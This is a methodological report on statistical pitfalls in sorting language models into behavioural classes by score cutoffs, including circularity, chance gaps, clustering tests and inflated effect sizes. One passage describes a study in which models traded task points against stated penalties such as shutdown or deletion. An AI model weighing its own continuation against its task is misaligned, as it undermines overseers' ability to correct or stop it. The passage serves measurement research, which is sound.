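# Data-driven cutoffs for behavioural classes of language models: circularity, sensitivity checks and validation

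## How models are sorted into behavioural classes by cutoffs

Language models, which are computer programs that answer or continue text, can behave differently even when they score equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning. One may change its answer as soon as a user disagrees, while another gives the same answer through five rounds of argument. To measure and name such differences, researchers have begun to score each model on a behaviour, rank the scores, divide the ranking at one or more cutoffs, and give all the models in each range the same label. A label such as "Guided" or "Independent" is easier to use than a column of decimals, especially for someone who only needs to choose a model for a job. It also suggests that models fall into distinct kinds. How far a reader should believe this depends on how the researchers chose the cutoffs, and some choose them by examining the same models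 they then label.

### From prompts to labels

The procedure starts with a set of prompts that could elicit the behaviour. To test whether a model gives way under pressure, a researcher might ask it whether remote work is more productive than office work, then disagree politely, cite authorities for the opposite view, and finally question the model's competence, noting after each turn whether the model has changed sides. The researcher repeats this with other topics and applies a scoring rule to the responses. This produces a behavioural score, a number that summarises how the model acted across all the prompts. For example, a model that changed sides in seven of ten scenarios scores 0.70.

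Once every model has a score, the researcher puts the scores in order and looks at the gaps between neighbouring scores. For example, these ten real scores measure how much a model turns towards the user's feelings: 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.38. The widest gap runs from 0.22 to 0.28. A cutoff is the score at which one class ends and the next begins. Placing it at 0.25, in the middle of this gap, leaves five models on either side. Models on the same side form a behavioural class. Some schemes use two cutoffs and put models that score between them in a middle category, often called Mixed, because they are too close to a class boundary to classify.

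The models whose scores the researcher used to choose the cutoffs are the derivation sample. If the researcher later classifies other models without changing the cutoffs, those models are a validation sample.

### Prompts within a model, models within a population

A behavioural score is based on a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The measurement error is the difference between the observed score and the score over all relevant prompts. Adding prompts reduces this error, but by less than their number suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that evaluators build their prompts from a modest number of templates, so responses to related prompts are similar.

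The rest of this report often uses three statistical terms. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a set of values from their mean. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups, so a d of 1 means that the group means differ by one standard deviation. A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 per cent.

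In an example from the red-team paper, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and judged the response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them. The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the independent units are still the 328 prompts. The interval applies only to Claude 2, no matter how many prompts are used.

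A claim about classes of models requires a sample of models as well as a sample of responses, because the classes are supposed to describe a larger population of models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises this problem for research on the internal workings of models, where it is unclear what studying particular models shows about others. The same doubt applies to research on behaviour. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) observes that responses from one model share its weights, training history and system settings. An analyst who counts them as separate participants gets confidence intervals that are too narrow.

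The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per cluster (here, per model) and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same cluster. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose ten models give 1,000 responses each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 200.8, so the 10,000 responses carry about as much information on the average behaviour of the population as 50 independent ones would. More prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above 10/0.2, which is 50. For a question about classes, the sample size is only ten, because a class is a group of models and each model contributes one point to the ordered list, however thoroughly the researcher has measured it.

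The unit of analysis can determine whether a correlation is statistically significant. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether models that echo the wording of an ethical instruction also apply values more consistently. Across 413 runs the correlation was 0.185, and one that strong would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Across the 24 combinations of model, instruction and language the correlation was 0.256, but one that strong would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Fukui treats the second analysis as primary because runs within a combination are not independent. The 24 combinations themselves come from only four models.

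Not every study needs the second layer. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed, which suits a ranking of six named models that isn't meant to apply to others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes by counting independent units such as distinct prompt conditions, which is sensible for work on a single model. But a claim that models fall into kinds covers more than the models tested, and small panels make such claims less reliable even when analysts choose the right unit. *GYROval* (2026) reports that conventional tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent have an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent on panels of 11 to 20 models.

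Models from the same developer or lineage also form families that share data, methods or weights, so two models from one family provide less evidence than two independent models.

### Where cutoffs come from

A researcher can set a cutoff before seeing any scores, based on what the label will be used for. If a company will not deploy an assistant that gives up a correct answer in more than one conversation out of twenty, its cutoff is 0.05, regardless of how the models on the market score. A researcher can also take the cutoff from a theory that predicts a change in behaviour at a particular value. People may dispute the company's tolerance or the theory, but neither cutoff is derived from the scores of the models under test.

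A cutoff can also come from a reference population. The researcher measures a large, relevant group once, publishes the distribution of scores, and calls a later model "high" if it scores in, say, the top tenth of that group. The label then has a definite meaning relative to the group, provided the group is worth comparing with. Behavioural research on language models mostly lacks such groups. In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jeong described the design of a temperament index and planned to establish the normal range of model temperaments before calling any model abnormal, but noted that nobody had yet done so.

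Without a purpose, a theory or a reference population, the researcher can only base the cutoff on gaps in the sample at hand. This creates a risk of circularity, which is the use of the same data both to choose a classification and to judge how good it is. The error requires both steps. A researcher who puts a cutoff at 0.25 and reports that five of the ten models listed earlier lie above it has described the ten models correctly. The reasoning becomes circular if the researcher then cites the empty space around 0.25 as evidence for two kinds of model, because that space was the reason for choosing 0.25. If the widest gap had been around 0.17, the researcher would have put the cutoff there, and the space around it would have looked just as convincing. The researcher would have found a gap around the cutoff however the scores fell, so the gap cannot support the classes.

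Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe the same mistake in neuroscience. Researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. They then split the neurons by baseline activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that was unusually quiet at one moment will tend to be less so at the next. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider selection justified when the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. For classes of models, that would mean judging them by something other than the scores used to define them, such as an outcome measured separately.

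### The Model Temperament Index

Jeong's index is a good example because its scores, cutoffs and labels are all public. The first full set of results appeared in April 2026. The index measures four axes of behaviour and reports them as continuous scores for researchers. Cutoffs convert these scores into a four-letter code for people such as product managers who need a quick characterisation. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong compared the code to the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types, and the scores to the Big Five personality inventory, which places people on continuous scales.

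The sample is ten models with openly available weights and 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They come from eight developers. Google's gemma2 and gemma3 are related, as are two versions of Meta's llama3.1, one with the usual training to follow instructions and one (the "base" model) without it. Jeong ran about 193 tests on each model, roughly 1,930 in all, using default system prompts and with random variation in the output switched off. Scripts scored the responses, mostly by counting keywords and applying simple rules, and no human rater checked the scores.

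Reactivity is the change in a model's output when the wording or context of a request changes but the task does not. One measure compares the keywords of paired responses. Another divides the difference in their lengths by the length of the longer one. Jeong's scoring rules define the reactivity score as the mean of the two measures, but the published scores match the length measure alone, to rounding, for all ten models. The printed codes label six models as highly reactive. If the published cutoffs were applied to the mean instead, only the base model would keep that label.

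A model's letter for Compliance depends only on its flip rate, the share of opinion scenarios in which it reversed its position at least once under escalating pressure. All the published rates are multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with ten scenarios. Jeong also measured obedience to formal instructions, such as a fixed number of sentences, and found that it did not correlate with the flip rate among the nine models other than the base model (r = 0.002).

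For Sociality, a script divides the number of words expressing empathy and rapport by the length of the response. The score is the difference in this rate between the model's response to a task with an emotional setting, such as an exhausted team, and its response to the same task without one. Resilience is the quality of a model's responses under stress divided by their quality without stress, averaged over three kinds of stress (overload, contradictory information and false premises).

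Jeong converts these scores into letters with the following cutoffs.

| Axis | High class | Mixed (–) | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Fluid (F), above 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Anchored (A), below 0.20 |
| Compliance | Guided (G), above 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 | Independent (I), below 0.30 |
| Sociality | Connected (C), above 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Solitary (S), below 0.15 |
| Resilience | Tough (T), above 0.70 | none | Brittle (B), 0.70 or below |

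The scores and codes below are as Jeong printed them, although several of the codes do not follow from the cutoffs above.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Reactivity | Compliance | Sociality | Resilience | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1 | Meta | 8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.95 | A–ST |
| mistral | Mistral AI | 7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 | FGST |
| exaone3.5 | LG AI Research | 7.8 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 | FICT |
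| qwen3 | Alibaba | 8 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 | AICT |
| gemma2 | Google | 9 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 | AGCT |
| phi4-mini | Microsoft | 3.8 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.96 | FIST |
| llama3.1-base | Meta | 8 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | FISB |
| deepseek-r1 | DeepSeek | 8 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.75 | F–CT |
| gemma3 | Google | 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 | A–CT |
| smollm2 | Hugging Face | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.93 | FGST |

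Jeong based the cutoffs on what Jeong calls natural clustering in the ten-model sample. Jeong acknowledges that deriving and applying them on the same sample is circular, describes them as provisional conventions for the current data, and plans to validate them on independent models. Jeong also reports that moving the cutoffs by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models. The Resilience cutoff of 0.70 instead repeats the value below which Jeong's protocol already counts a drop in quality as a failure. That makes it closer to a cutoff chosen for a purpose, though Jeong gives no reason for choosing 0.70. Jeong measured four of the models first, to settle the design, and the other six afterwards with a fixed protocol, but used all ten to set the cutoffs, which left no validation sample.

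The circularity affects only some of the index's findings. Jeong's main statistical result, that the four axes are largely independent, uses the continuous scores and so does not depend on the classes. It is still limited by the small sample. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, the same figure that Makin and Orban de Xivry give for a study of ten people. The argument that temperament does not depend on size is more vulnerable to the circularity. Jeong supports it partly by noting that smollm2 and mistral share the code FGST despite a fourfold difference in size, but whether two models share a code depends on where the cutoffs lie.

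The codes also group very few models together. The ten models have nine different codes (Jeong counts eight), and FGST is the only code shared by two models. With a middle category on three axes, the scheme allows 54 codes, so a sample of ten leaves most of them unused and can hardly show whether any code corresponds to a distinct kind of model.

### Four types from four models, and tiers by convention

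Fukui's study covers more than 600 simulations in which ten agents talked for sixteen turns while a scripted facilitator raised the social pressure on them. The four models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Sonnet 4.5. Fukui scored deliberation (keywords for conditions, other people's perspectives and alternatives), consistency of values across dilemmas, and recognition of other agents as individuals. Fukui then derived four types from high, middling and low values on these measures, with one model in each: Output Filter for GPT-4o mini, Defensive Repetition for Llama, Critical Internalization for Qwen and Principled Consistency for Sonnet.

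Fukui states no numerical cutoffs. This hardly matters for deliberation, because GPT-4o mini and Llama average between 4.0 and 9.4 while Qwen and Sonnet average between 39.2 and 45.3, and any cutoff between those ranges gives the same division. For consistency, no single cutoff on the averages reproduces the labels, because GPT-4o mini counts as low with 0.300 in English while Qwen counts as middling with 0.265 in Japanese. Fukui wrote down twelve predictions before analysing the profiles, and eight held, including that GPT-4o mini would deliberate least and that Llama would be the most consistent. These results give the ordering of the models some support from outside the data, but they do not support the boundaries between types, and a type with one member only describes that member. Fukui calls the typology a framework for generating hypotheses, developed inductively from the data.

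Cutoffs can also come from convention. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a game in which the choice worth the most points carried a stated penalty for the model, such as a period of shutdown, or competed with an offer of free time. These penalties and offers fell into six categories, each with eleven levels of intensity. Each model gave 50 responses at each level, which makes 550 for each of the 48 pairs of model and category. Each pair is classified separately, so a model can be in one class for shutdown and another for free time.

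Three of the four tiers require a statistically significant effect of intensity. An "adaptive" trade-off also needs a Cohen's d above 0.8 and a gradual change in behaviour. A "threshold-based" one needs a d above 0.5 and either a gradual change or a clean switch, and a "weak" one needs a d above 0.2. Everything else counts as no trade-off. Of the 48 pairs, one was classed as adaptive, four as threshold-based, seventeen as weak and twenty-six as no trade-off. The d cutoffs are the conventional values for small, medium and large effects in the behavioural sciences, so they were not taken from gaps in these results. Mikaelson and colleagues set the limits for "gradual" and "switch" themselves, and they concede that their thresholds for the range of behaviour are somewhat arbitrary.

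A borrowed cutoff can still fit badly. Mikaelson and colleagues compute d by dividing the difference between a model's choices at intensities 0 to 5 and at 6 to 10 by the spread across intensity levels for that model. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points when the stated risk of deletion was zero and refused them at every higher level, which is about as complete a change as the game allows. Its d is only 0.58, because it refused the points at five of the six lower levels as well as at all the upper ones. GPT-5 barely reacted to a loss of computing power, with a range of 6 percentage points across all eleven levels, but its d is 3.18. It is in the bottom tier only because Mikaelson and colleagues also treat a range of 0.1 or less as no trade-off, a condition that appears in their explanation of the tiers but not in the formula for the weak tier.

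## Why gaps appear in small samples without real classes

Random scores are almost never evenly spaced. Suppose we draw ten models from a population with no classes, in which every score between two limits is equally likely (a uniform distribution). Some of their scores will still fall close together and others far apart. A gap is therefore evidence of classes only if it is wider than the gaps that chance produces.

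### The largest gap to expect by chance

Take n scores and treat the lowest and highest as fixed. The other n − 2 fall at random between them and divide the range into n − 1 gaps, so the average gap is 1/(n − 1) of the range. The largest gap is wider on average:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / (n − 1)

The formula follows because random gaps behave like independent waiting times divided by their total. Imagine n − 1 alarm clocks, each of which rings after a random wait averaging one minute and is equally likely to ring at any moment, however long it has already run. With all the clocks running, the first rings after 1/(n − 1) minutes on average. The next takes a further 1/(n − 2) minutes on average, and the last, running alone, takes a further full minute. The longest wait therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) minutes, and the sum of all the waits averages n − 1 minutes. Dividing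 the first average by the second gives the largest gap's average share of the range.

For ten models the sum is 2.83, and dividing by nine gives 0.31. The largest gap therefore takes up almost a third of the range on average, compared with 0.11 for the average gap. The smallest gap averages only 1/81 of the range, so a random sample of ten typically contains both tight clumps and a wide empty space.

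The same reasoning shows how wide a gap must be to count as unusual. A particular gap exceeds a share x of the range with probability (1 − x)^(n − 2), and a sample of n models has n − 1 gaps. With ten models, only one random sample in twenty has a gap wider than 48% of the range.

| Number of models | Average gap | Expected largest gap | Width exceeded in 1 sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
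| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Adding models narrows the largest gap but makes it larger relative to the average gap. The largest gap is 2.8 times the average with ten models and 3.8 times with twenty-five.

Real scores often thin out towards the extremes, so a uniform distribution is a convenient but imperfect comparison. In samples of ten from a bell curve, the gap between the two highest scores averages 0.54 standard deviations, while the gap between the middle two averages 0.25. A single model can therefore easily stand apart at one end even when the population has one peak and no classes. Gaps also appear if models from the same family score alike and form clumps. These gaps reflect which developers the researcher happened to sample.

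### The gaps in the Model Temperament Index

We can compare these figures with the gaps in the Model Temperament Index (MTI) because Jeong (2026) attributes its cutoffs to natural clustering and publishes the scores, some to three decimals. Jeong did not compare the gaps with those expected by chance, but doing so requires only the published scores and the formula.

The Sociality scores run from 0.12 to 0.377, a range of 0.257. The largest gap, between phi4-mini at 0.22 and deepseek-r1 at 0.28, is 0.06 wide, or 0.23 of the range. The largest gap expected by chance is 0.31 of the range, and about 84 per cent of random samples of ten would contain a gap wider than 0.23. The next two gaps are 0.19 and 0.17 of the range, close to the chance averages of 0.20 and 0.15. Jeong's upper cutoff of 0.25 lies in the largest gap, but a gap of that size is unremarkable. Jeong also describes the models as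 clustering above 0.30 and below 0.20, although two of the ten, phi4-mini and deepseek-r1, fall between those values.

The Reactivity scores run from 0.114 to 0.564. The largest gap is 0.12 wide, or 0.27 of the range, which is again less than the average expected by chance. It separates the base version of llama3.1 from the other nine models, and neither cutoff is near it. The cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.30 are instead very close to the scores of two models, qwen3 at 0.201 and smollm2 at 0.295. The second-widest gap, from 0.225 to 0.295, is inside the Mixed class. A search for the widest gaps would therefore not have produced these cutoffs.

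Compliance is harder to assess because the flip rates come in steps of 0.1 and several models tie. The largest gap is 0.30 of the range, about what we would expect by chance. The four models with a flip rate of exactly zero may not be a separate class, because a model with a long-run flip rate of 10 per cent would still show no flips in ten independent scenarios 35 per cent of the time.

The exception is resilience, where the base model scores 0.54 and the next model, deepseek-r1, scores 0.75. That gap is 0.49 of the range, and only about 4 per cent of uniform samples would contain one as wide. It is still weak evidence for a class, because a gap this unusual would appear by chance on at least one of four independent axes about 15 per cent of the time, and it again isolates a single model. The uniform comparison also fits this axis badly, since eight of the ten models score between 0.92 and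 0.97, close to 1, which means no loss of quality. Scores crowded near a limit leave wide gaps at the other end even without classes.

The classes may still be real. A gap on Sociality would have to be about 0.12 wide, twice the observed width, to be unusual at the one-in-twenty level. Two real classes separated by an empty third of the range would usually go undetected, because 35 per cent of random samples contain a gap that wide. The Sociality scores do cluster a little, with three models between 0.12 and 0.14 and three between 0.33 and 0.34. Two classes with a blurred boundary could produce that pattern, but so could similarity between related models, since the lower cluster includes both versions of llama3.1 and the upper one includes both of Google's gemma models.

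### Methods that always return groups

Researchers often use an algorithm to choose cutoffs, which makes the cutoffs reproducible but does not show that real boundaries exist. The best-known algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance between the scores and their nearest centres. "Natural breaks", a method that mapmakers use to colour regions by income or rainfall, applies the same criterion to a single ranked list. Both methods return k groups for any list with at least k different values, even if the list has no real groups, because they only compare ways of dividing it into k groups.

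In a list of ten evenly spaced scores, no gap is wider than any other, yet k-means with k = 2 divides the list in the middle and accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in the scores. With k = 3, it accounts for 89 per cent. These figures come from cutting an evenly spaced list into pieces, so neither measures the quality of the classification. A good fit can't justify the number of groups either, because raising k always improves the fit until every score has its own group.

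### Tests for the existence of groups

Statisticians have developed tests that can return "no groups" as a result. These tests are based on different assumptions about what a population without groups looks like, and the result can depend on the assumption.

The dip test checks whether the distribution of scores has more than one peak. Plotting the share of scores at or below each value gives a rising staircase. If the population has one peak, the corresponding curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined the dip as the greatest vertical distance between the staircase and the closest curve of that shape. The researcher then compares the dip with those of uniform samples of the same size. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that uniform samples are used because, in large samples, no other single-peaked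 distribution produces a larger dip.

The dip test assumes very little about the shape of the data, but it detects peaks, and two classes need not produce two peaks. Two bell curves of equal size and spread merge into one hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, which simulated samples with 15,500 points from each of two bell curves, the dip test became reliably significant only when the separation reached about 2.4 or 2.5 standard deviations. A sample of ten models contains far less information. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, cite a standard inequality that bounds how far a sample's cumulative distribution can stray from the true one. At the 95 per cent level, the bound is 0.43 for ten scores and 0.04 for a thousand, on a scale from 0 to 1.

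Silverman's test also counts peaks, but it measures how much the scores must be smoothed to leave only one. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that it has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples, though its unadjusted form can be too cautious. In the simulations of *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016), the dip test classified one bell curve with a few outliers as unclustered, while Silverman's test classified it as clustered. The result could therefore depend on the choice of test when a single base model stands apart on an axis.

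A quicker measure, the bimodality coefficient, combines the asymmetry of the scores with the weight of their tails, and researchers read values above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks. *Good things peak in pairs* notes that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test. The coefficient is also nearly useless for ten models, because even two groups of five identical scores, the clearest division possible, would reach only 0.57 with the usual correction for sample size.

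The gap statistic (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001, *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*) compares the spread within the groups that an algorithm finds with the spread expected in reference data without groups, typically drawn from a uniform distribution. Despite its name, it does not measure the distance between neighbouring scores. If two groups fit the real scores no better than they fit the reference data, the method can return one group. This corrects the main fault of k-means, which divides scores into the requested number of groups even when no real groups exist. However, the gap statistic suits well-separated groups, and behavioural classes may well overlap.

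SigClust replaces the uniform reference with a bell curve. It divides the data with k-means at k = 2 and calculates the cluster index, the share of the total variation that lies within the two groups. It then does the same for samples simulated from a single bell curve fitted to the data, and the p-value is the proportion of simulated samples with a smaller index. A small p-value shows that the scores are unlike a bell curve, which is weaker than showing that they form two classes. The best division leaves 36 per cent of the variation within groups in a large bell-shaped population but 25 per cent in a uniform one, so with a large enough sample SigClust would reject even scores drawn from a uniform population. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) acknowledges that uniform data may not count as a single cluster when a cluster is defined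 by a bell curve.

The difference matters for Sociality, where the best division leaves only 14 per cent of the variation within groups. That figure is low partly because the division was fitted to ten scores and partly because the scores are spread fairly evenly, with slight bunching. SigClust might well reject a single bell curve here even though the largest gap is ordinary. It is also an odd choice for a temperament axis, which has one measurement per model. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) explains that SigClust was developed for data with many measurements on few cases. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) adds that the standard version could not validate a division between a few outliers and the rest, which is the division suggested by the Reactivity and Resilience scores.

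A researcher can also fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two, and compare how probable each makes the data. The mixture always fits at least as well, so the researcher has to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Hall and Stewart (2005), in *Theoretical analysis of power in a two-component normal mixture model*, explain why the chi-squared distribution, the standard reference for such comparisons, is unsuitable for this test. If there is only one group, the second curve has no definite position or size, and the improvement does not follow the usual chi-squared pattern as the sample grows.

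*Sample-size calculation for tests of homogeneity* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2016) gives the number of cases that two better-behaved tests need. For two bell curves whose means lie Δ standard deviations apart, with a share γ of the population in one of them, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent significance level is about 12.4 / [γ(1 − γ)Δ²]². Detecting two equal classes takes 198 models if Δ is 1 and 13 if Δ is 2. If one class holds only a tenth of the models, a Δ of 2 requires 96. By the same formula, ten models would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting two equal classes 2.1 standard deviations apart, and twenty-five would give the same chance at a separation of 1.7.

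These numbers are too optimistic for behavioural scores. The formula is a large-sample approximation and assumes the researcher already knows the spread within each class. Without that knowledge, wide variation among the scores could mean two narrow classes or one broad population. Using more prompts would not tell these apart, because the real differences between models of the same class would remain.

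### Power in simulated samples

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, measured power by simulating populations with known groups and two measurements per case. They drew samples of 10 to 160 cases and ran three algorithms on them. K-means assigns each case to one group, c-means allows partial membership, and HDBSCAN groups cases in dense regions and may leave others unassigned. The researchers counted a sample as clustered if its silhouette score was at least 0.5. This score compares each case's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and it approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 100 samples in which the researchers detected two equal groups.

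| Algorithm | Cases | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 10 | 22 | 34 | 58 | 82 | 96 |
| k-means | 20 | 7 | 10 | 55 | 92 | 100 |
| k-means | 40 | 0 | 3 | 38 | 97 | 100 |
| c-means | 10 | 25 | 56 | 77 | 95 | 100 |
| c-means | 20 | 12 | 32 | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| HDBSCAN | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HDBSCAN | 20 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 61 | 80 |

Separation between groups matters much more than sample size. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that k-means had adequate power only when the separation, Δ, was about 4 or more, at which point two equal groups hardly overlap. *The Bimodality Index*, a method for finding two-peaked patterns in gene activity, rates a separation of 4 as strong, 3 as weak and 2 as very weak. Unequal groups are harder to find. When one group held a tenth of the population, k-means with ten cases detected the division 55 per cent of the time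 at a Δ of 4 and 71 per cent at 5.

The success rates for samples of ten are misleadingly high. At a Δ of 1, k-means succeeded in 22 per cent of samples of ten, 7 per cent of samples of twenty and none of the samples of forty, whereas a real signal should be easier to detect in larger samples. The likely explanation is that small samples often look clustered by chance, and these simulations count that as a success because the population does contain groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues found no false positives in populations without groups, but they checked this only with samples of 120.

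Their threshold also fails when there is only one score per model. Ten evenly spaced scores split in the middle have a silhouette score of 0.56, which would count as clustered. The Sociality scores reach 0.71, but this is weak evidence of real classes because scores without any structure also pass the threshold.

Dalmaijer and colleagues advise researchers to use cluster analysis only when they expect large separations, and to include 20 to 30 cases for each expected group. An axis with three classes would need 60 to 90 models, drawn from many families.

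## How dividing models by a score exaggerates the difference between groups

After dividing models at a cutoff, researchers often report how far apart the groups are. The groups usually look very different because the division puts high scores on one side and low scores on the other. To find out how much of the difference comes from the division, we can take a population with no classes, divide it at a cutoff and calculate Cohen's d.

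### One bell curve, cut at the median

Suppose the standardised scores follow a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher splits them at the median, which is also 0.

The mean of the upper half of a standard normal distribution is twice the height of the curve at its centre, or 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. The lower half is a mirror image with a mean of −0.798, so the two means are 1.596 standard deviations apart.

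The spread within each half is smaller than in the whole population, because each half has lost everything on the other side of the cutoff. The squared scores average 1 in the whole population and also in each half, since squaring removes the sign. The variance within a half is this average minus the square of the half's mean, 1 − 0.798² = 0.363. Its square root, 0.603, is the standard deviation. Therefore:

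d = 1.596 / 0.603 = 2.65

By convention, a d of 0.8 already counts as large. Two real classes of equal size with means 2.65 standard deviations apart would form two visible humps, but this population has only one. Dividing the models by score raises d because it separates the group means and reduces the spread within each group.

The figure would still be 2.65 if all the models were identical and their scores differed only through normally distributed measurement error. Testing more models doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise.

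### Without the middle third

Some researchers compare only the highest and lowest groups. If each group is a third of the population, the cutoffs are at −0.431 and 0.431. The mean of the upper third is the height of the normal curve at 0.431 divided by the share of the population above it, 0.364 / 0.333 = 1.091. The mean of the lower third is −1.091, so the two means are 2.182 apart. The squared scores in the upper third average 1 + 0.431 × 1.091 = 1.470, so the variance within that third is 1.470 − 1.091² = 0.280 and the standard deviation is 0.529.

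d = 2.182 / 0.529 = 4.12

Dropping the middle third widened the difference between the means by 37 per cent and narrowed the spread within each group by 12 per cent, although the population is the same. If every score between two limits is equally likely, d is even larger, at 3.46 for the two halves and 6.93 for the outer thirds.

The Sociality scores of the Model Temperament Index show the same jump in d. Splitting them at 0.25 gives a d of about 4.5. Jeong's published cutoffs put two models in the Mixed class, and comparing the remaining High and Low classes gives a d of about 6.8, close to what the outer thirds of a uniform population would give.

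### Why a significance test adds nothing

A significance test on the same score will usually find a significant difference between the groups. If ten models' scores are drawn from a bell curve and split into the top five and bottom five, a typical t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without using the scores, but here the scores determined the groups.

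The problem is clearest with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten, and only two of them select the five highest or the five lowest scorers. A median split always separates the five highest from the five lowest, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, for any ten different scores.

### Same score, tied quantity, separate outcome

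A comparison between groups can be informative only if it could have come out differently. How far it could depends on how the compared quantity relates to the score that defined the groups. If the two have a correlation of r and both follow bell curves (jointly, so that the relation is a straight line), a median split gives:

d = 1.596r / √(1 − 0.637r²)

| Correlation with the defining score | d, upper half against lower half | d, top third against bottom third |
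|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.66 | 2.38 |
| 1 (the same score) | 2.65 | 4.12 |

When researchers compare groups on the score that defined them, r is 1 by construction, so the result gives no information about the models. A 2026 screen of twenty frontier models reported group differences of this sort, which its author later withdrew.

The overlap is harder to notice when a quantity is algebraically tied to the score but has a different name. Sociality, for example, is the rate of empathic wording in emotional tasks minus the rate in neutral ones. Suppose the two rates are unrelated and vary equally across models. The difference then has a correlation of 0.71 with the emotional rate and −0.71 with the neutral rate. After a median split on Sociality, the high group would use more empathic wording in emotional tasks than the low group, with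 a d of 1.37. A researcher might report this as a finding about emotional tasks, but it follows from the subtraction. Averaging has the same effect. Resilience is an average over three kinds of stress, and if the three were unrelated and varied equally, a median split on the average would still give a d of about 1.0 on each.

An outcome measured separately has no such built-in correlation. To test the Compliance classes, a researcher could record how often users talk each model out of correct advice in real conversations. The outcome and the score have to come from different responses, because an unusual response used for both can shift both and correlate their errors.

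If the groups also differ on a separate outcome, the score predicts that outcome, but this doesn't show that the models fall into classes. In the table, a straight-line relation between score and outcome with a correlation of 0.5 gives a d of 0.87 in a population without classes. To be evidence for classes, the label would have to predict the outcome better than the score does, even though the label carries less information.

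Small samples also make this comparison unreliable. With five models on each side, d must exceed 1.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a true d of 0.87 can reach significance only if the observed d is larger than the true one. Makin and Orban de Xivry show the same effect in simulated correlations between unrelated variables. The false-positive correlations were roughly between 0.5 and 0.75 with 15 cases, but between 0.2 and 0.25 with 100.

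### Double dipping

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called this circularity "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A simulation on Kriegeskorte's page at MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows that selecting for one difference can also inflate a related one. The simulated brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. When the region was chosen for a large difference between A and D, the difference between A and B became significant at p < 0.01, although its true value was zero. Both differences include the measurement for A, so selecting locations where A was high by chance inflated both. The false difference disappeared when independent data defined the region.

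The mistake was common in published work. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in a year. Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that 57 of them, or 42 per cent, contained at least one case of double dipping.

### Tests that allow for the grouping

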